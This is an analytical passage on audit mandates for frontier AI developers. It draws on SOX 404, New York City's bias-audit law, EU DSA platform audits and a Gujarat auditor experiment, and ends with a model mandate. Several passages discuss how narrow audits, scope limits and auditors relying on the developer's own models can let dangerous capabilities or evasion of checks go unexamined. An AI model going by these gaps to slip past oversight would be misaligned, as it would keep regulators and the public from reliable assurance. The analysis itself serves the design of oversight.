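### Auditing Standard No. 5 and its effect on costs

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the first standard for auditing companies' internal controls. Auditors still had to give an opinion on whether the controls were effective, but they had more freedom in how to reach it. They were to start with company-wide controls and concentrate on the accounts where a material error was most likely. The old standard had required a "walkthrough" of every major class of transactions, in which the auditor follows a transaction through the company's systems.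 The new one specified what the auditor needed to learn and allowed other ways to learn it. It also discussed controls against fraud earlier in the text and identified fraud by managers as a higher risk.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, surveyed company executives about their costs in the winter of 2008–09. The SEC Office of Economic Analysis' *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (2009) gives these figures for companies that needed an auditor's attestation:

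| Cost per company | Before the 2007 reforms | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |
| Total, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | −13% |
| Fees for the controls audit, mean | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Fees for the controls audit, median | $358,000 | $311,000 | −13% |

The whole fall cannot be attributed to the new standard, because the SEC gave managers new guidance on their own assessments at the same time, and costs tend to fall as a company gains experience. Among companies complying for the first time, the survey found no statistically significant fall in mean total cost. The split between fees for the controls audit and other audit fees is also uncertain, because auditors often do not itemise them.

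A working paper by Kinney and Shepardson, which the SEC study cites, provides better evidence that the standard mattered. Among companies having their first controls audit, audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005, 91% in 2006 and 54% in 2007. Because each year's companies were new to the requirement, their own experience cannot explain the smaller increase in 2007. Their auditors had more experience by then, but the increase shrank much more in 2007 than in earlier years.

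There is little sign that the cheaper audits were less useful. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, and most thought the benefits of section 404 had not changed much over time. The group was small and gave only opinions, but its members had reason to notice if the audits had become less reliable.

Costs have since risen for some companies. In KPMG's *The 2025 SOX Survey* (2025), 45% of respondents reported higher costs in the 2024 financial year, citing reasons that included the PCAOB's changing requirements and the extra work needed to satisfy auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in 2025 that auditors' fees for section 404 are still not itemised, which makes the trend hard to measure.

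### New York City's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Pramana* (2026) explains that the city's rules define the audit as a test for differences in selection rates between protected groups.

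The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 80 of 200 women (40%), the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor reports the number without deciding whether the tool is fair. The work is close to an agreed-upon procedure, although the law calls it an audit.

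If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on each side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

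Even this audit leaves the auditor some choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city did not specify whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. If the software treats men and women equally but recruiters then reject more of the women than the men it recommends, an auditor who tests only the software will report no difference. The auditor also has to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

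*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that covered the employer's governance and risk assessment as well as the required ratios, because the auditors considered a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. The law requires the ratios only as a minimum, and employers can agree to a wider audit, so the wider scope was not drift. But an employer that wants to comply as cheaply as possible has little reason to agree.

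### What a fixed calculation leaves out

An auditor can follow the city's method perfectly without considering whether the software picks people who are good at the job. The required categories cover sex, race and ethnicity, so the calculation can also miss discrimination against older or disabled candidates. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found further problems with data quality. They developed software to automate these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also know the calculation well.

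An audit of a developer's safety test could have the same weakness. An auditor who had to report only the test date and the score could not start judging the release, but would also have no reason to mention the 23% from the repeat test.

The audits also cover only employers that commission them. Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that decides its software does neither can skip the audit, and no auditor will examine that decision.

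The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch employers that wrongly skip the audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It has since promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

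### Judging risk on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a much more open task. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties ranging from handling complaints to keeping records, including the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights, public debate or public health.

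Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the DSA's detailed audit rules require auditors to analyse whether the mitigation is "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This substantive review goes beyond asking whether a decision was reasonable, because a reasonable measure can turn out not to work.

Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. All except Wikipedia received a "negative" overall opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Auditors had to give this opinion to any company that had not complied with every mandatory provision, so it is weak evidence of how well the companies managed risk.

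The opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were much more favourable. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that most conclusions on these duties were "positive" or "positive with comments". Only X, the social network, received negative ones. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to give an opinion on some of these duties.

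### Auditing without benchmarks

There were no settled benchmarks for how well a platform should manage systemic risk, so most auditors checked whether a company had a documented process, had linked its risks to its mitigation measures and had the right paperwork. For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature before launch, which a platform must do if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. None of them said that a particular feature should have been assessed, because that would have required a view on what counts as critical.

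Auditors also borrowed definitions from the companies they audited. Facebook's auditor, EY, had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and it relied on Facebook's definitions. Under one of these, a decision on a complaint could take 72 hours and still count as "timely". Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY said that any of the company's definitions was inadequate. An auditor who accepts every definition checks only whether the company follows its own reading of the law. A reviewer of Anthropic might similarly have to accept the Responsible Scaling Officer's reading of the company's policy.

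EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn included similar statements. Recommendation algorithms determine much of what people see on these services, so the auditors' conclusions did not cover one of the most important possible sources of risk.

Auditors have a partial defence. Most of the detailed rules concern how a company assessed its risks, and Holznagel concedes that this could support a procedural reading. An auditor who invented a standard for healthy public debate would also be making a decision that arguably belongs to regulators. But these are reasons for caution about positive conclusions as well as negative ones, because an auditor with no way to tell whether mitigation is effective cannot have a high level of confidence that it is.

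The rules also let auditors object to a company's benchmarks without failing it, since a "positive with comments" opinion may include remarks on those benchmarks, according to the text on EurLexa. Auditors who accepted lax definitions without comment were therefore doing less than their mandate allowed. The law firm Cooley compares the Illinois audit, which includes an assessment of internal controls, to the DSA's. Illinois auditors could easily make the same mistake with definitions in a developer's framework.

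### Duties under investigation, and X's change of auditor

Auditors gave no opinion on many of the duties that the European Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, arguing that the Commission might hold important contrary evidence. An association of audit firms that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the Digital Services Act, and notes that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. Albert thinks the firms were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

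Here, the same fear that caused too much testing under section 404 led auditors to do too little. Auditors of financial controls could protect themselves by testing more, but DSA auditors had to judge whether a risk was under control, and the safest response was to say nothing.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not belong to the association and gave opinions on duties that were under investigation. It concluded that X had failed to assess how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risk. X claimed it had assessed the risks from data separately but did not produce the assessment. FTI could identify this gap by checking for the document, without judging whether the data were dangerous.

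Another of FTI's criticisms came closer to judging the merits of X's policy. X limited the spread of some borderline posts instead of removing them, and treated this only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought the policy could also increase risk, because more of those posts stayed online, and expected X to assess both effects. FTI needed some view of the policy's possible effects to make this criticism, but the criticism was within its mandate because the DSA allows auditors to judge how diligently a company assessed its risks.

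X rejected FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round, in November 2025, it hired BDO, a member of the association. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Among the 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X may have had reasons other than FTI's criticism, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence. Other auditors could still reasonably conclude that a critical report may lose them a client.

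### The Commission's response

By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may skip duties under investigation, and it does not appear to have done so since. It fined X €120 million that month for breaking transparency rules, but its investigation of how X manages systemic risk remained open.

The auditors' need for benchmarks also remains largely unmet. In *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA*, the Brussels think tank CERRE recounts its call for agreement on what good risk management looks like. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, published its first report on systemic risks in 2025, covering the most prominent risks and some of the measures companies take against them. A list of common measures can help an auditor notice a missing one, but the auditor still has to decide whether the measures are enough. *Identifying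 and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) adds that the board needs to examine the companies' own assessments more critically and draw on research by academics and civil society groups.

The PCAOB told auditors what they had misunderstood within months of the first section 404 audits, and it replaced the standard two years later. Platform auditors have completed two rounds of audits without comparable correction, so a company choosing an auditor for the third round can treat the cautious approach as normal practice.

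## Rules for drafting audit mandates and appointing auditors

Platform auditors in Europe had broad questions and few benchmarks, and most fell back on checking paperwork. A more precise mandate could have specified what they had to reach a conclusion about and on what evidence. But people who design AI audits disagree about how much a mandate should limit the auditor.

### Whether limits are desirable

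Homewood and colleagues, in a paper from the research centre GovAI, start with the narrow question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They then set out three ways to answer it, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
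| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn key promises into checks | Turn promises into a detailed set of checks |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result | Publish a summary report |
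| Response to breaches | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until all key areas comply |
| Timing | No schedule | Yearly | Yearly |

They think a leading developer could manage either of the first two plans in its first review. Under the minimalist plan, a reviewer could confirm that the developer in the hypothetical example had a responsible officer, but might never learn when it ran its hacking test. Even under the comprehensive plan, the reviewer does not judge whether the framework is good enough.

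Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company and to adjust their scope as issues emerge. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a model shortly before the developer loosens a filter. With a narrow scope, they argue, a company can keep its promises in form and leave critical risks unexamined. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

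| Level | Typical length | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the developer's tests, and the developer followed its release rule | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
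| AAL-3 | Several years | The developer ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The developer complied, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | Entirely new ways to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

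The two papers conflict less than they appear to, and Brundage and Homewood each contributed to both. An audit can cover many subjects on narrow grounds. For example, an auditor could check whether a developer followed its release rules for every model it runs, including internal ones. This would prevent many abstraction errors without requiring the auditor to judge any release. The example of an AAL-2 conclusion is also a finding about compliance. However, an audit on narrow grounds cannot show that a framework is too weak.

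One argument for narrow grounds is that readers can compare the results. Two auditors with the same files should agree on whether a test took place within 30 days of release, but are much less likely to agree on whether a safeguard was reasonable. Indian courts differed widely in how often they accepted claims of patent illegality under the same section of the law, though their cases may have differed too.

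Narrow grounds can also protect secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But secrecy also depends on what the auditor can access. Apple's monitor had narrow questions to answer, yet the text of his mandate let him copy "any documents".

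An auditor who approves a release decision shares responsibility for it, and after an accident the developer and the auditor could each blame the other. If the auditor reports only on compliance, only the developer has judged the risk.

Finally, developers may agree more readily to a limited review. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and a developer can refuse a voluntary audit. This is the weakest of the four arguments, since Anthropic asked METR for a review of substance. Developers' consent also matters much less once a law requires the audit.

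### Grounds and thresholds

Nobody has tried the rules below together in a frontier AI audit. They are inferences from the older cases, and each can fail.

A mandate should list every ground on which an auditor may fault the developer and state that there are no others. After India's Parliament wrote that an arbitral award conflicts with public policy "only if" it meets certain conditions, the courts gave up their broadest reading of "public policy". But ICSID's list of grounds for annulling an award was closed from the start, and some committees still stretched "manifest excess of powers" to cover mistakes of law. A closed list keeps out new grounds but doesn't stop people from reading the existing ones more broadly, so each ground should name something an auditor can check.

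Homewood and colleagues suggest that the developer, or a firm it hires, turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, a developer might promise to keep its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. A developer could do both and still have an outdated safety case. It could also write controls that it knows it will pass, so someone else should approve them.

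A mandate needs to define the words it uses to rank breaches. Illinois leaves "material" undefined, and ICSID committees have disagreed for decades about whether "manifest" means obvious or serious. A workable definition would treat a breach as material if it could have changed the information the decision-maker had. An auditor can apply this test without asking whether the decision was right. The words "could have" leave room for argument, but a fixed number would be easier to exploit. If the mandate excused any test up to five days early, developers would soon treat 35 days as the limit. A definition also does not limit how much work auditors do, since auditors of financial controls had a definition of material weakness and still searched for lesser flaws.

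### Evidence and judgement

A mandate should limit the evidence for a breach to what the developer knew or held when it made the decision. England's 2025 arbitration reform similarly limits the evidence in challenges to a tribunal's jurisdiction. However, limiting the evidence does not stop a reviewer from exceeding its mandate on questions of interpretation. The *Sempra* committee refused new testimony but still annulled the award because it disagreed with the tribunal's interpretation of a treaty.

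The developer will usually control the files, so if it could choose what to put in the record, it could leave out an embarrassing test. The record should therefore include everything relevant that existed on the date of the decision, and the auditor should list what it requested and did not get. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The main drawback of limiting the record to that date is that the auditor cannot use a better, later test to show that the developer's test was too weak.

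The mandate should also expressly forbid the auditor to substitute its judgement for the developer's, and this ban should apply to every ground on which the auditor can find fault. India's ban on reviewing the merits covered only one part of public policy, and judges then reviewed them in other ways. To apply the ban, an auditor can assume that the developer's judgement was right and ask whether there would still be a fault. For example, an officer who approved a release without opening the test results is at fault even if the model was harmless.

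A timid auditor could use such a ban as an excuse to accept any review recorded in the minutes. The mandate therefore needs to state explicitly that auditors can object to sham reviews. This power could also widen the mandate, because an auditor who thinks a decision was foolish may find it hard to believe that anyone seriously considered it.

### Conclusions and dangers outside them

The mandate should specify which conclusions an auditor can give. In Europe, almost every platform got a negative overall opinion, so readers learned little from it. A conclusion on each requirement would be more useful. "Could not determine" should be one of the options, because Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers to find some promises too vague to check. The auditor should have to give a reason each time it uses that option, or it may do so whenever a finding would be awkward. Brundage and colleagues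 also recommend that the report state its level of assurance, what it leaves out and why.

A set form should also exclude remarks on the merits. The *CMS* committee let most of an award stand but added that an appeal court would have had to reconsider it. An AI auditor who adds that a compliant release looks dangerous would do something similar, with a greater effect on the public. But forbidding such remarks can keep a real danger out of the report, much as New York's bias audits can leave out discrimination that the required calculation misses.

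Auditors therefore need a separate channel for reporting serious dangers outside their scope. Apple's monitor had one for evidence of antitrust violations, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers one for imminent catastrophic risks. Requiring that a risk be imminent is probably too strict for a compliance auditor, because a model can lack the safeguards it needs for months before anyone misuses it.

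The notice should present the evidence and its limits, without a finding on compliance. It should go to the developer's board and a public official at the same time, since the board could ignore a notice that no one else received. An official without technical staff might also ignore it, so the law should set a deadline for a reply. Auditors may also send too many notices. If they fear blame for a missed danger more than wasting an official's time, they will forward every odd result, and officials will stop reading the notices carefully.

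Employees need access to the channel because they may know of dangers that no auditor would find in the files, but fear could keep them from using it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, as writing that former colleagues worry about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. Whoever is right, employees who believe him have a reason to stay silent, and a law protecting people who use the channel would help only if they trusted it.

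Sending a notice could also bias the audit, because an auditor who has just warned an official about a model may be tempted to call a small breach material. A regulator could check for this by comparing the auditor's rating of that breach with its ratings of similar breaches at developers it had sent no notice about.

### Disputes and changes of scope

Someone other than the auditor and the developer should settle disputes about scope. Apple and the government disagreed for about four months about the monitor's powers, until an appeal court settled the main points in a short order. ICSID has no body that can settle such disagreements for its committees, which still disagree about what the same words mean. Anthropic lets its own executives resolve ambiguities in its policy, which gives the company under review too much control over the questions.

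Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation so that disputes do not hold up the audit. Without a fast process, a developer could challenge every request until the audit period ended. The mandate should also name a substitute mediator in case the post falls vacant, as the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body did.

Those who set the mandate should be able to widen it, but only through a dated, public procedure. Because Anthropic dates its policy versions, readers can distinguish an authorised widening from drift, even though the company's practice changed before the text did.

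A procedure for changing a mandate can be too difficult to use. WTO members have never used their power to overrule an interpretation, and governments fought over appointments instead. But if changes are too easy, a developer can narrow the mandate after a bad report. Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations after finding breaches of its own rules. That may have been sensible, but a change that narrows an outside audit should take effect only after the next audit.

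### Choosing and keeping the auditor

Some developers will have to choose auditors soon. The Trump administration's AI task force has set a deadline for the external auditor that the White House Accord calls for (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The Accord does not name the auditors (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*), and some in the audit business want rules for them. In the opinion piece *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, which is a good question even though her firm sells AI assurance and might gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals.

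The best evidence that the choice of auditor matters comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to commission yearly audits from firms that they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

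- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool.
- Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced check by another team.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

At the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, and the plants under it also reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better hiring does not fully explain the improvement.

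An outside body should therefore select AI auditors. California's advisers have suggested that officials could do so. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of random assignment. Their second team could also measure the same pollutants at the same place within weeks. A second AI auditor could similarly recheck a test date or a log, but a recheck could not settle whether a safeguard was adequate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about narrow audits than about wide ones. An outside body can also choose auditors badly, and random assignment gives auditors less reason to improve their methods.

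An auditor should serve a single fixed term, so that it has no reason to please anyone to win a renewal. The European Union, China and India proposed the same for members of the WTO's Appellate Body. A fixed term is weak protection by itself. Gujarat barred audit firms from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and threatened to revoke the certificates of dishonest ones, but false reports were still common. Each change of auditor also means losing knowledge of the company, which is hard to replace when few people have it.

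Nobody should be able to remove the auditor during its term except for a stated cause, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or ignoring a ruling on scope. Otherwise, as Judge Cote reasoned in the Apple case, a company could remove any monitor by attacking him. This protection may also keep a merely mediocre auditor in place until the term ends. A developer can also effectively remove an auditor by cutting off its access, so the body that settles scope disputes should be able to restore that access.

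### Skills, cooling-off periods and pay

An audit team needs both technical and auditing skills, which few organisations combine. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. A joint team could cover both, but each firm might assume that the other had done a check that neither did. Brundage and colleagues would put a lead auditor in charge and make it responsible for the whole report.

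Expertise can also encourage auditors to drift beyond their mandate, as James Crawford's knowledge of the law of necessity may have done on the *CMS* committee. Technical specialists on an AI audit should therefore answer the lead auditor's questions and leave the conclusions to the lead. Because the lead may then miss the importance of what the specialists found, the specialists should have their own access to the danger channel.

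An auditor without financial ties to the developer may still depend on its technology. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues for grades of independence, partly because auditors increasingly use AI agents built on the same family of models as the system they are auditing. Such agents may fail in the same ways as that system. If an auditor used the developer's own model to search its logs, both the auditor and the developer could overlook the same problem.

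Cooling-off periods should apply to people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. ICSID requires no such gap between reviewing awards and writing them. A long period would be hard to apply in AI, where Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do specific technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead understands the work well enough to challenge those employees.

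Pay should depend on neither the auditor's hours nor its findings. Apple's monitor charged by the hour, and the appeal court thought this was bound to produce conflict. A flat fee removes the reason to prolong the work but rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible. In Gujarat's old market, for example, audits often sold for less than it would have cost to take the readings. Random checks by a second auditor are the obvious way to deter this. Part of the fee can still depend on accuracy, as in the Gujarat experiment, as long as a clean report earns no more than a critical one.

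It is unclear who should pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by regulators and a levy on the industry, but decline to recommend any of them until there is more research. The sums need not be large. At their highest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, yearly audits of six developers would cost $3.6 million in total, while the Illinois duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

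### A model mandate

The following text was written for this reference, based on the rules above, and no legislature or developer has adopted it. Its time limits are illustrative, except for the 72-hour limit, which comes from the FRONTIER Act.

1. **Question.** The auditor decides whether the developer followed its published safety framework for every model it released or used internally during the year.
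2. **Grounds.** The auditor may report a breach only if the developer missed a required step or took it at the wrong time, if someone without authority took the step, if the record of it is false or missing, or if the step was a sham because nobody considered the required evidence.
3. **Materiality.** A breach is material if, for a reason other than chance, it could have changed the information available to the person who made the decision.
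4. **Record.** The auditor may use anything the developer held or knew on the date of the decision. It may rerun the developer's tests in the same way, but may not use a different test to establish a breach. It lists every request that the developer refused.
5. **Judgement.** Under every ground, the auditor accepts the developer's genuine judgements about risk and safeguards.
6. **Conclusions.** For each requirement, the auditor reports "followed", "breached, not material", "breached, material" or "could not determine", with reasons. The report states that the auditor did not assess whether any model was safe, and contains no other comment on safety.
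7. **Danger.** An auditor with evidence that a model probably lacks safeguards against a catastrophe sends it to the developer's board and the state safety office within 72 hours, then stops investigating. The office replies within 14 days. Employees may use the same channel, and nobody may punish them for it.
8. **Disputes.** A named arbitrator, or a named substitute, settles disputes about scope within ten days and publishes the ruling. The audit continues meanwhile.
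9. **Changes.** The legislature may change this mandate by a dated, public amendment. A narrower mandate takes effect only after the next audit.
10. **Appointment.** The safety office selects a lead auditor with audit experience and a technical team for one term of three audits, and may remove them only for misconduct or a conflict of interest. Lead auditors may not work for a developer in the two years before or after the term. A levy on developers pays a fixed fee.

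Clause 5 covers promises of a result, such as "adequate" safeguards. The auditor reports whether the developer genuinely found the safeguards adequate, without judging their adequacy itself. This limit leaves out some of what an Illinois auditor might have to examine.

### The mandate applied to the invented example

The developer tested its model 33 days before release instead of within 30, so the auditor reports a breach. The auditor then checks whether the developer altered the model after the test. If it did, the breach is material, because a later test might have given a different score. Otherwise, it is not material.

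Without the words "for a reason other than chance", almost any mistimed test could be material. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the model's true success rate with the developer's prompts is 18%. A second run would reach 20% by chance about one time in three.

To verify the 18% score, the auditor checks the log and perhaps reruns the developer's test. The framework required stronger safeguards only for scores of 20% or higher, so the auditor reports that the developer followed it. The auditor is not allowed to object that 18% was too close to the threshold, because how much margin to leave was the developer's decision.

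The 23% cannot appear in the public report, because it came from better prompting than the developer used. The auditor must consider sending it through the danger channel. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 23 successes in 100 tasks would make it nearly 80% likely that the true rate with better prompting is above 20%. With 230 successes in 1,000 tasks, the figure is about 99%. Either figure is high enough to count as "probably", provided the hacking ability could lead to a catastrophe. The auditor sends the board and the safety office the score, the prompts and the number of tasks, and leaves them to decide what to do.

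Readers of the public report would see one immaterial breach but not the 23%. The statement that the auditor did not assess safety makes this less misleading, but many people will still read the report as reassurance. The safety office could publish the number of notices it receives, but with so few developers, even a count might identify the model and attract people who want to misuse it.

An auditor that obeys clause 4 may never get the 23%, since it has no reason to try better prompts. If 20 models score just under 20%, and five of them would exceed it with better prompting, all 20 could get clean reports. The channel would catch only the dangers that an auditor or employee happened to notice. Finding the rest would require a second reviewer that is free to choose its own tests. That reviewer would still need wider grounds to object that the 20% threshold was too high.
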